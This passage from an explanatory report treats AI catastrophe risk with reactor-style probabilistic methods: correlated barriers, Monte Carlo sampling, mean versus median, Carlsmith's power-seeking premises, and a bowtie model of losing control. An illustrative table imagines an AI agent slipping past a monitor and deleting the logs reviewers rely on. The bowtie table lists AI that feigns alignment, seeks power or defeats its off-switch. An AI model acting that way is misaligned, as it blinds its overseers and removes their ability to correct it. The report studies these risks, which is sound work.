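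At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants doubted that the available data justified very detailed models, and warned that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Adding inputs also creates more pairs that might be correlated. Five inputs form ten pairs, and ten inputs form 45. Most current AI risk models, including the cyberattack models built with Murray and colleagues' method, avoid estimating these correlations by treating inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues say that this is rarely justified, because capabilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

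### Three kinds of dependence

Barriers can depend on each other for different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source of dependence | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| A shared cause in the world | One power cut disables both the monitoring software and the electronic locks | Separate power supplies |
| One failure weakens another barrier | An AI agent gets past the monitor and deletes the logs that human reviewers read | Logs that the agent can't reach |
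| Shared ignorance, called state-of-knowledge correlation | Nobody knows how well any of the safeguards works against a new kind of attack | Tests using that kind of attack |

The careless developer was a shared cause, so an analyst who knows which developer is involved can treat the three safeguards as independent. That doesn't work for the agent that deletes logs, because its success against the monitor directly changes what the reviewers can see. The reviewers might miss 10% of escapes with complete logs and 60% with altered ones, and the analyst should use 60% in the chain. One barrier's failure can also make the next less likely to fail, as when a break-in sets off an alarm and the defenders become more alert.

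State-of-knowledge correlation arises because one unknown value enters the calculation several times. If that value is higher than the analysts think, they have underestimated the probability of every stage that uses it. This correlation would exist even if the barriers never affected each other and had no common cause of failure.

### How shared ignorance changes the result

Suppose a pathway has three stages, each with an uncertain probability that experts describe as Beta(0.5, 4.5). The mean is 10%, but the distribution is very lopsided. The true value has about an even chance of being below 5% and an 8% chance of being above 30%.

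If the three probabilities are unrelated, so that learning one says nothing about the others, the mean of their product is the product of their means: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If all three stages have the same unknown probability p, the analyst needs the mean of p³ instead. For a beta distribution this is

E[p³] = α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)(α + β + 2)]

With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, it comes to (0.5 × 1.5 × 2.5) / (5 × 6 × 7) = 0.0089. This is about nine times as high, although the experts' distribution for each stage is the same. Most of the increase comes from the 8% chance that p exceeds 30%, which accounts for 78% of the result.

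The chain rule gives the same answer. The first stage has a probability of 0.1. If it happens, p is probably higher than the experts thought, and the probability of the second stage rises to 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. If that happens too, the probability of the third rises to 2.5 / 7 = 0.36. The product of the three is 0.0089. An expert who answers 0.1 for every stage makes the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver.

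The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the experts are. With the much narrower distribution Beta(50, 450), the mean is still 0.1, but the shared value gives 0.00105, only 5% more than assuming independence. Reactor engineers with long records for their pumps are closer to this case, while analysts judging untested AI safeguards are closer to the wider distribution.

When any one of several routes is enough for disaster, shared ignorance lowers the overall probability rather than raises it. If three routes each have a separate unknown probability with a mean of 0.1, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 27%. If they share one unknown probability with a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, which has the same mean, the chance is 23%, because the disasters then tend to occur together. An analyst therefore needs to check whether disaster requires every stage or only one before adding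 a safety margin for correlation.

### Bounds, common-cause factors and copulas

The simplest way to handle dependence is to calculate an upper bound. A pathway can't be more probable than its least probable stage, so three stages with an unconditional probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of at most 0.1. They reach this limit only if they always happen together, as Budnitz and colleagues assumed for diesel generator failures in an earthquake. If the stages were independent, their joint probability would be 0.001. The analyst can stop there if the decision would be the same at both values, but often it won't be, because one is 100 times the other.

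The upper limit of 0.1 is also much higher than the 0.0089 from shared ignorance, because stages that share an unknown rate can still happen separately, like throws of the same loaded die.

Reactor analysts often use a common-cause factor, the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause affecting all similar parts at once. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and the common-cause factor is 0.1. A common cause then defeats all three with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and separate causes defeat each of them with a probability of 0.09. The chance that all three fail is about 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107, about 11 times the figure for independent safeguards. Almost all of that chance comes from the common cause, so adding a fourth safeguard of the same type would hardly help. Reactor analysts can estimate the factor from maintenance records. For AI, it is another number that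 experts have to judge, though a single number is easy to vary.

A copula represents correlated uncertainty about the inputs by joining their separate distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. In a common version, a computer draws correlated random numbers from bell curves, converts each into a percentile, and reads off the value at that percentile in an expert's distribution for the corresponding stage. A draw near the 95th percentile for one stage will then usually come with high draws for the others.

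The simplest copula mixes the two extremes. If there is a 50% chance that one unknown value governs all three stages and a 50% chance that they are unrelated, the mean in the beta example is 0.5 × 0.0089 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.005. The 50% is hard to choose, and Jackson and colleagues warn that such additional parameters may be too uncertain to justify including them. The popular bell-curve copula has a further weakness when used for catastrophes, because unless the correlation is perfect, it makes the most extreme values occur together less often than an analyst might expect.

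### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network shows where the dependence comes from. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a "parent" to each "child" it directly influences. Each child has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states.

In the example of the three safeguards, "developer is careless" would be the parent of all three. The network needs seven numbers, which are the 20% chance of carelessness and two failure probabilities for each safeguard, one if the developer is careless and one if not. Without this structure, an analyst would have to supply 15 numbers, because four yes-or-no variables have 16 possible combinations and the probabilities must sum to 1. If one safeguard weakens another, the analyst adds an arrow from the first to the second. When the dependence comes from shared ignorance, the parent is the unknown rate.

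The analyst also has to specify how often a parent's value changes. A power cut may affect one attack and not the next, so a simulation should draw that value again for each attack. But an unknown failure rate stays the same for every attack until someone changes the safeguard. If a simulation of 100 attacks draws a new rate for each one, the high and low draws average out and the result understates the analyst's uncertainty.

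Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks to judge when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable. They criticise AI companies for relying on yes-or-no cut-offs and undefined terms such as "meaningful" uplift. Their sample threshold is crossed if AI is changing attackers' methods dramatically or faster than defences can adapt. They break this into smaller variables, using phishing as an example.

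Their variables include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well they target individuals, how much of the attack AI can automate, and how many attacks take place. In one trial they cite, an automated system that researched its targets got 54% of them to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Recorded phishing attacks rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, but the count doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI. In a network, "attack volume" can have several parents, so an analyst has to specify how much the availability of AI tools contributes and how much other factors do, such as the quality of phishing filters.

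The final node could have states from "low" to "intolerable". An analyst can change one variable and see how the probabilities of these states change, which helps to identify which capability would add the most risk if it improved, or which defence would remove the most. The paper also claims that Bayesian networks cope with scarce data better than Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates a result many times with randomly drawn inputs, because such simulation typically needs historical datasets. But Murray and colleagues run such simulations on expert judgements, so this advantage is doubtful. The clearer benefit is that readers can see which dependencies the analyst has assumed.

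Filling in the tables takes the most work. In the phishing example, attack volume has four states. If it has two parents with four states each, its table has 16 rows. With five such parents it has 1,024 rows, and each row needs three independent probabilities. An expert who took one minute over each number would need 51 hours for this one node. Analysts can reduce the states to "success" and "failure", but the model then ignores partial successes, such as an attacker who steals some passwords and gets no further.

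A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, meaning a series of arrows that returns to the node where it began. This rules out a cycle in which better phishing leads companies to install better filters, which leads attackers to change their methods. Analysts can get round this by copying each variable for every month or year, with arrows running from one period to the next, but this greatly increases the number of probabilities to estimate. They can instead keep the network simple and revise it frequently, including its arrows, since a change in attackers' methods may create a dependence that the old diagram doesn't contain.

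## Propagating the uncertainty and reporting the mean

Analysts calculate the probability of a pathway by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Experts give a distribution for each stage rather than a single number, so the product is uncertain too. Analysts have to work out how uncertain it is, which engineers call propagating the uncertainty, and then choose which number to report first. For example, the same answers to one survey about AI takeover yield 1.6%, 9.7% or 17%, depending on how analysts combine them.

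### Monte Carlo simulation

Analysts usually propagate uncertainty by Monte Carlo simulation, which takes five steps:

1. Write the result as a formula, such as the product of the stage probabilities.
2. Give each input a distribution, and link any inputs that share an unknown value.
3. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
4. Calculate the result from those values and store it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times, then sort the stored results.

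The average of the stored results estimates the mean. When the results are sorted, the middle one is the median, and the one with 95% of the results below it is the 95th percentile.

Take a pathway with six independent stages about which the experts know nothing at all, so that every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible for each stage. One run might draw 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, which multiply to 2.4%. The next might draw 0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, which give 0.43%. This case is simple enough to work out exactly where the results settle after many runs:

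| Summary of the product | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.6% |
| Median | 0.34% |
| Geometric mean | 0.25% |
| 5th percentile | 0.003% |
| 95th percentile | 7.3% |

The mean is the product of the six stage means, (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. For the geometric mean, we average logarithms. The natural logarithm of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is −1 on average, so six of them sum to −6 on average, and the geometric mean is e⁻⁶. We calculate the other rows from the negative logarithm of the product, which follows a gamma distribution with shape 6. Its median is 5.67, so the median of the product is e^(−5.67), or 0.34%.

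The distribution is very lopsided. About 76% of the runs fall below the mean. The highest tenth of all runs account for 60% of the mean, and the lower half account for 3%. An analyst who does too few runs may therefore miss the ones that contribute most to the mean. With 200 random runs, the estimated mean would typically be wrong by 0.24 percentage points, or 15% of the mean. With 10,000 runs, the typical error falls to 2% of the mean.

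### Latin hypercube sampling at Surry

Ten thousand runs take almost no computing time when the model is a product of six numbers, but a reactor study has to follow every run from the first equipment failure to the release of radioactive material and the resulting deaths. Gorham, Breeding and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* how the teams behind NUREG-1150 kept this manageable by building relatively fast models for each part of the analysis, automating the links between them, and choosing the random values efficiently.

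In Latin hypercube sampling with 200 runs, the analyst divides each input's distribution into 200 bands of equal probability and draws one value from each band. The analyst then shuffles each input's 200 values separately. The first run uses the first value from each shuffled list, the second run uses the second value, and so on.

This guarantees that the draws for every input cover its whole range. With ordinary random sampling, there is a 37% chance that none of 200 draws comes from the top 0.5% of an input's distribution. With Latin hypercube sampling, exactly one draw does. The shuffling still leaves to chance whether high values of several inputs occur in the same run. In the six-stage example, Latin hypercube sampling would reduce the typical error of the mean from 0.24 to about 0.18 percentage points. That is a useful gain, but if a model of AI risk runs in a fraction of a second,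 analysts can simply use more runs.

NRC used 200 runs for the Surry plant. One of them, "observation 4", gave the frequency of 3.4 in 100 million per year for the accident in which a relief valve sticks open after a power failure. Other runs used different values for several of the same failures. NRC picked observation 4 as its example because it was the median of the 200 runs for the risk of early deaths.

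In observation 4, this accident's group has a frequency of 4.8 in 10 million per year. The mean over all 200 runs is ten times higher, at 4.8 in a million per year. NRC notes that the factor of exactly ten is a coincidence, but a large gap is to be expected with a lopsided distribution. The group's most frequent sequence makes up half of its frequency in observation 4, but about three quarters of its mean frequency. A reader who studied only this "typical" run would therefore underestimate both the frequency of the group and the importance of its leading sequence.

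### Separating ignorance from chance

A simple simulation can mix uncertainty from ignorance with uncertainty from chance, and readers need to know how much comes from each. Analysts separate them by nesting two loops. The outer loop draws possible values for unknown quantities, such as the true rate of catastrophes. The inner loop holds those values fixed and simulates chance many times.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.1, and a 90% chance that it is 0.0001. The true risk is unknown but stays the same every year. The outer loop picks one of the two figures, and the inner loop uses it to generate perhaps 1,000 histories of 50 years each. For each year, the inner loop draws a random number between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe occurs if the number is below the yearly risk.

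About 99.5% of the histories contain a catastrophe if the outer loop draws the high risk, and about 0.5% do if it draws the low one. A single loop that drew a new risk for each history would give the correct overall average, 10.4%, but would not show that the true probability is close to either 0% or 100%.

A formula can often replace the inner loop. Here the formula is 1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰, where r is the yearly risk. NRC likewise averaged over the weather within each run, because nobody can predict which way the wind will blow on the day of an accident. Each of the 200 runs produced a risk curve, and NRC summarised the curves with four statistical measures.

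### Why the probability of a single event is a mean

A decision-maker may need one probability for an event that can happen only once. The laws of probability determine what it has to be. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the possible states of the world that the outer loop draws from. Exactly one of them is the true state, so

P(catastrophe) = P(w₁) × P(catastrophe | w₁) + P(w₂) × P(catastrophe | w₂) + …

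This is the average of the conditional probabilities, each weighted by the probability of its state. For the two yearly risks, it gives 0.1 × 99.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 10.4%. If the unknown probability p has density f(p), the sum becomes the integral of p × f(p), which is the mean of p. The median and the geometric mean don't follow from these laws.

A betting example shows the problem with alternatives to the mean. A bookmaker sells tickets that pay $100 if a safeguard fails a planned test. She thinks the failure probability is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Over many cases like this, she would pay out on 10% of her tickets, so she has to charge $10 to break even. The geometric mean of 1% and 19% is 4.4%. If she used it to set a price of $4.40, she would lose an average of $5.60 per ticket.

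The width of the distribution doesn't affect the price. She should charge the same $10 if careful testing has shown that the failure probability is exactly 10%.

### The danger of compounding a mean rate

The reported mean has to be the mean of the probability being estimated. A common shortcut is to average the yearly risk first and then compound that average over the whole period. In the 50-year example, the mean yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0001, or about 1%. Compounding this over 50 years gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, almost four times the correct answer of 10.4%.

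The shortcut fails because it treats each year's risk as a new random draw from the two possible values. But surviving the early years is evidence that the risk is low. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the yearly risk is 0.1 has fallen from 10% to 3.7%, and the risk for the eleventh year has fallen from 1% to 0.4%, yet the shortcut still uses 1%. It would be correct only if the risk were redrawn at random each year.

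The mean rate does give the correct expected number of events if they can happen more than once. Over 50 years that number is about 0.5, because there is a 10% chance of five catastrophes. Someone who reads 0.5 expected events as a 50% chance of at least one makes a similar mistake.

The error is negligible for small risks over short periods. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.3% a year, both methods give 1.0% over five years. The error becomes serious when some plausible rates are high enough to make a catastrophe likely within the period, as in many estimates of AI risk over several decades.

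### Why regulators use means, and why seismologists argue about them

Reactor regulators compare the mean frequency of an accident with their safety goals. One reason is that the mean gives the expected number of accidents, which is what matters to a regulator responsible for many plants. Another is that adding the means of separate pathways gives the mean of the total, which generally isn't true of medians. Suppose there are ten independent pathways, each with a 20% chance of carrying a yearly risk of 1% and an 80% chance of carrying none. The median risk of every pathway is zero, so the medians add up to zero. But the expected total is 2% a year, and there is an 89% chance that at least one pathway carries the risk.

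The disadvantage is that a few high values can determine the mean. Analysts often describe an uncertain frequency with a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve with spread σ. Its mean is e^(σ²/2) times its median, so the gap grows very quickly as the distribution widens:

| 95th percentile divided by median | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
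|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 30 | 8.5 | 85% |
| 100 | 50 | 92% |

If the 95th percentile is more than about 220 times the median, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile. A report could then correctly give a mean and say the true frequency is probably far lower.

Earthquakes cause this difficulty in reactor studies. The NRC found that large earthquakes account for a significant portion of the estimated seismic core damage frequency at Surry and at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. There is little data on how often such earthquakes strike the eastern United States, so Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute used expert judgement extensively when they drew hazard curves for the region.

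Seismologists disagree about whether engineers should use the mean or the median of such curves. Suppose nine experts say very strong shaking hits a site once in a million years, and a tenth says once in 10,000. The median is one in a million per year, but the mean is about 11 in a million, and 92% of it comes from the tenth expert. Cutting that expert's weight from 10% to 5% would reduce the mean to about 6 in a million and leave the median unchanged. Supporters of the median therefore object that a mean can depend almost entirely on one unusual opinion and the weight someone chose to give it.

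Supporters of the mean reply that the tenth expert may be right. The median would be the same if that expert had said once in ten years, so it doesn't reflect how bad the unlikely possibilities are. For a catastrophe this seems the stronger argument, since the unlikely possibilities are the reason for doing the assessment. But if 92% of a mean comes from one expert's estimate, analysts should examine that expert's reasoning closely and tell readers how much the mean depends on it.

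### A 1.6% estimate of AI risk

A similar argument arose over an estimate of the probability of AI takeover. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in the subject, 14 of whom called themselves experts or marginal experts. They gave probabilities for six stages leading from the invention of human-level AI to an out-of-control system permanently disempowering humanity. The average answer was lowest, at 57%, for the AI gaining enough power to disempower nearly everyone, and highest, at 97%, for strong incentives to build such systems. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%.

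Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to why we see no alien civilisations. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six stages and multiplied the answers together. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more. Bates summarised them with a geometric mean and reported 1.6% as the community's best guess.

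The essay attributes the drop from 18.7% to the fact that a high answer at one stage can't offset a low answer at another. Four stages at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a 100% answer at the sixth stage can't raise this. That explains why most runs give low results. But uncertainty about independent stages does not lower the mean of their product, which equals the product of their means. The rare runs with high answers at every stage make up for the many low ones.

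The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was about 9.7%, and the fall from there to 1.6% comes entirely from using a geometric mean instead. The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% also comes from the choice of average. The 18.7% estimate used the geometric mean of the odds at each stage, which answers such as 99.9% affect strongly. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the same answers gives about 9.7%, the same as the simulation.

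Critics objected that betting odds should follow the arithmetic mean, for the same reason that the bookmaker has to charge $10. The essay's results show that 1.6% can't be the overall probability. If 5% of the runs put the risk at 50% or more, those runs alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5%. Bates accepts that one could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and asks readers to focus more on the distribution than on any single number.

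The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme answers, but at the low end. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each stage raises it from 1.6% to about 7%. A single answer of 0% would have made it zero, but Bates had changed all answers of 0% to 1% and all answers of 100% to 99%.

The simulation also wrongly treats the stages as unrelated. It combines answers from different people, so it loses the relationship between each respondent's answers. Pooling experts stage by stage has the same flaw. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers together and then taking the arithmetic mean of the results gives about 17%. That is a better starting point than 1.6% for estimating this community's probability of catastrophe, though people who follow AI risk closely are probably more worried than most.

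Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists the essay among the third-prize winners but notes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. The essay's most useful argument holds despite the criticism. With a mean of 10%, everyone might know that the risk is about 10%, or we might live in either a low-risk or a high-risk world and not know which. Research is more valuable in the second case.

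Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk, but has drawbacks that society considers as bad as three percentage points of risk. If the risk is known to be 10%, the measure removes five points, for a net gain of two, and research to determine the risk would add nothing. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, adopting the measure without knowing which has the same average gain. But if research first revealed the true risk, society could adopt the measure only if the risk is 19%, for a net gain of 6.5 points. The average gain would then be 3.25 points, so the research would be worth 1.25 points.

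Bates also looked for the stages that best separate runs with a risk below 3% from those above 35%. For an AI acting out of control, the stage that separated them best concerned whether the system could gain enough power to disempower humanity or whether people could contain it. Bates recommends that funders study this stage more, and that recommendation doesn't depend on which average one prefers.

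However, calling the runs "worlds" can be misleading, because survey respondents could give only single numbers, not ranges. Someone who answers 50% may believe the chance really is 50%, or may be unsure whether it is 1% or 99%, and the simulation treats both answers the same. The resulting distribution mostly measures disagreement among respondents, and it may be wider or narrower than the uncertainty a well-informed person should have.

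### What to report

A useful report gives the mean together with enough information to show where it comes from. Consider again the invented company whose AI agent causes 0.0026 catastrophes per year on average. The least certain input was the 0.1 chance that society's defences fail after an extreme challenge has broken containment. Suppose the experts describe this input with the lopsided distribution Beta(0.5, 4.5), which has a mean of 0.1, and treat the other inputs as known. The company's report could then look like this:

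| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0026 per year, or 1.3% over five years |
| Percentiles | 5th: 0.0006 per year; median: 0.0016; 95th: 0.0079 |
| Main contributors | Extreme challenges supply 77% of the mean; uncertainty about society's defences supplies all of the spread |
| Sensitivities | 0.0051 per year with a fourth, rarer level of challenge; 6.0% over five years if extreme challenges double in frequency every year |
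| Assumptions | Constant rates, no unlisted pathways, and no uncertainty in the other inputs |

The 6.0% is the five-year probability averaged over all possible values of the uncertain input. Compounding the mean rate would give 6.3%.

The factors that contribute most to the mean can differ from those that contribute most to the spread, so a report should list both. For example, a common stage whose probability is known precisely may supply much of the mean and none of the spread. Analysts can find what drives the spread by fixing one input at a time and checking how much the range narrows. Readers can then use the list for the mean to decide where to reduce the risk and the list for the spread to decide where to improve the estimate.

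Analysts use sensitivity analyses for questions to which they can't or don't want to assign probabilities. According to NRC, the specialist reports behind NUREG-1150 present their seismic risk results this way, showing how they change with different earthquake frequencies, assumptions about the containment building, and regional effects such as a lack of shelter or blocked evacuation routes. An AI assessment could similarly show how its results change depending on when a new generation of systems arrives, or on which of two camps of experts is used when nobody knows how to weight their views.

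Analysts should state, among their assumptions, which uncertainties the percentiles include. The percentiles in NUREG-1150 include uncertainty about the frequency of accidents, their progress inside the plant and the release of radioactive material. Gorham and colleagues note that the percentiles exclude uncertainty about the consequences outside the plant, so the published ranges for deaths are probably too narrow. The scope of the analysis also matters. NRC considered only accidents that begin at full power, and it analysed fires and earthquakes at just two of the five plants. Its advisory committee on reactor safety warned that only people with a thorough understanding of these limitations should use the results, and the NRC staff agreed.

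Readers are likely to mistake a 95th percentile for a worst case. The company's 95th percentile is 0.0079 per year, but that figure is based on extreme challenges staying as rare as they are now. If they double in frequency every year, even the mean reaches 0.0326 in the fifth year.

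## Estimates of AI takeover built from conditional stages

The best-known staged estimate of AI catastrophe comes from Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith split one route to disaster into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. Others have since re-estimated the premises, put distributions on them, and used Carlsmith's numbers as inputs to other models.

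### Carlsmith's six premises

The end state is an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He calls the systems that might cause it APS systems. They make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy.

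| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | His main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | His own forecast, informed by research at Open Philanthropy, his employer |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems might do the same work |
| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing might remove or expose the problem |
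| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures should come first and prompt a response |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

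The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises, such as a system that someone builds out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

He doesn't claim much precision. His results ranged from about 1% with low values for the premises to about 40% with high values, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to just under 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

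In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reasons in the note. Small changes to the premises' probabilities would be enough. Raising the third to 55%, the fourth to 75% and the fifth to 50% brings the product to 10.2%.

Carlsmith's estimate for the first premise, 65% by 2070, is now the most outdated and looks too low. In 2021 the leading language models mostly completed text, whereas developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks on a computer, although people can still dispute whether any of them meets the full APS definition. Raising the estimate to 100% increases the product only to 7.9%, so this change alone can't explain Carlsmith's revision. Shorter timelines might also have changed his other estimates, though. He was hopeful about the third premise partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem,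 and most of that time would be lost if APS systems arrived early.

### What superforecasters made of the premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, some of whom were AI experts, to review the report and estimate the probability of each premise. Open Philanthropy funded the exercise, which Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The forecasters first answered alone, then moved to a shared platform where more superforecasters joined them and they could challenge each other. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's latest answers.

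| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith's product so far | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

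The superforecasters' probability of reaching the end of the third stage, where dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, was twice Carlsmith's. They were more hopeful about what people would do next, and by the fourth stage the two cumulative probabilities are close again. Nearly all of the final gap comes from the last two stages. The fifth, which is about whether people could still stop AI systems that had already done enormous damage, contributes a factor of eight. The "concerned" and "sceptical" groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also disagreed about society's response.

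The sixth premise accounts for a factor of 2.4 in the difference between Carlsmith's estimate and the forecasters'. Carlsmith regards this premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to them. If the forecasters had accepted his 95% for it, multiplying their probabilities for all six premises would have given 0.5%.

When the superforecasters estimated the probability that all six premises were true, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, because the median of the forecasters' own products need not equal the product of their medians. Some forecasters may also have allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy, which the survey asked them about.

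Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters about events decades away, and he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

Open Philanthropy had also collected reviews from 12 other people, including AI safety researchers and philosophers. Nine of them gave a probability for every premise, and their medians, in order, were 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%. They agreed fairly well with the superforecasters on the first three premises but differed widely on the last three.

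Their individual answers varied widely around these medians. David Thorstad gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and reached 0.00002% overall. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares replaced the last five premises with two, gave each 95%, and reached an overall estimate above 77%.

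### Distributions in the Analytica model

A project called Modelling Transformative AI Risk rebuilt the argument in Analytica, a program that displays models as diagrams. Users can enter their own probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith and the reviewers. They can also replace each probability with a distribution whose width reflects how much the reviewers disagreed. The modellers used a logit-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve.

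The modellers started from Carlsmith's numbers and gradually widened all six distributions. The median probability of catastrophe fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. As with Bates's 1.6%, the apparent fall in risk comes from the choice of summary statistic. The modellers point out that the effect reverses if one treats survival, instead of catastrophe, as the outcome that needs six things to happen. Widening the distributions then lowers the median probability of survival, so catastrophe looks more likely, but the mean avoids the distortion in both cases.

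The model draws the six values independently, which does affect the mean. The modellers acknowledge that the premises are probably correlated, and the nine complete sets of reviewers' answers show how much this can matter:

| Calculation from the same 54 answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each reviewer's answers, then take the mean | 11.2% |
| Take the mean for each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |
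| Multiply each reviewer's answers, then take the median | 3.5% |
| Take the median for each premise, then multiply | 9.6% |

The first result is twice the second because reviewers who assigned a high probability to one premise often did the same for others. The first result is the better summary for someone who trusts all nine reviewers equally, but Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's estimates account for almost three quarters of it.

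The other addition is a set of "outside views", which estimate the risk by comparison with other cases rather than step by step. One compares humans facing smarter machines with the species that humans have displaced. The user chooses how much credence to give each comparison and how much weight it gets against the six premises. With a plain weighted average, for example, someone who gets 5% from the premises and 20% from an outside view, and gives the premises three times as much weight, ends up at 8.75%. Two users can easily see where they differ, but the data don't determine the weights, so the model has no single answer.

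### Pilditch's Bayesian network

Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inference, objected that a single chain does not show when one cause affects several stages. For example, an incentive to build advanced AI affects both whether people build it and whether they deploy it. He put the propositions into a Bayesian network, took most of his assumptions from existing estimates, and simulated the uncertainty in them.

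The network gives a probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 1.7% (±1.25 percentage points) by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. If AGI has been built by 2070, these probabilities rise to 5.3% by 2070 and 11.2% by 2100.

The lower figure for 2070 reflects different inputs as well as the better treatment of dependence. The network's 1.7% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and 5.3% chance given AGI imply about a 32% chance of AGI by 2070, roughly half of Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems. Given that the systems exist, Carlsmith's premises imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe, compared with the network's 5.3%. The lower chance of building the systems therefore reduces the estimate by a factor of two, and the later stages reduce it by a further factor of 1.5.

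One of Pilditch's teaching examples also shows why adding structure doesn't by itself lower a probability. He first supposes a 30% probability that building AGI is feasible and an 80% probability that someone builds it if so, which gives 24%. He then adds a 60% probability that incentives are present. If AGI is feasible, someone builds it 90% of the time with incentives and 5% of the time without them. The answer drops to 17%, and he calls the first figure an overestimate. But the new numbers imply that, if AGI is feasible, someone builds it 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56% of the time, not 80%. The estimate fell because the inputs changed, and the network is useful because it exposes such inconsistencies.

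### A bowtie model of loss of control

A preprint released in June 2026, before peer review, uses more of the engineers' tools. Its bowtie diagram has an undesired event in the middle, the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows threats that lead to the event unless preventive barriers stop them, and the right side shows the consequences that follow unless other barriers limit the harm. The preprint uses a fault tree to calculate the left side and event trees to calculate the right.

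Each threat contributes its starting probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its barriers:

| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers and their failure probabilities | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | 15% | Containment 0.6, computing limits 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 18% | Safety tests 0.5, international rules 0.55, computing limits 0.4 | 2.0% |
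| AI that only pretends to share its developer's goals | 20% | Training to accept correction 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% |
| AI whose values people can no longer correct | 12% | Oversight 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% |
| AI that defeats its off-switch | 14% | Hardware failsafe 0.65, spare off-switches 0.6, computing limits 0.4 | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Licensing 0.45, international rules 0.55 | 2.5% |

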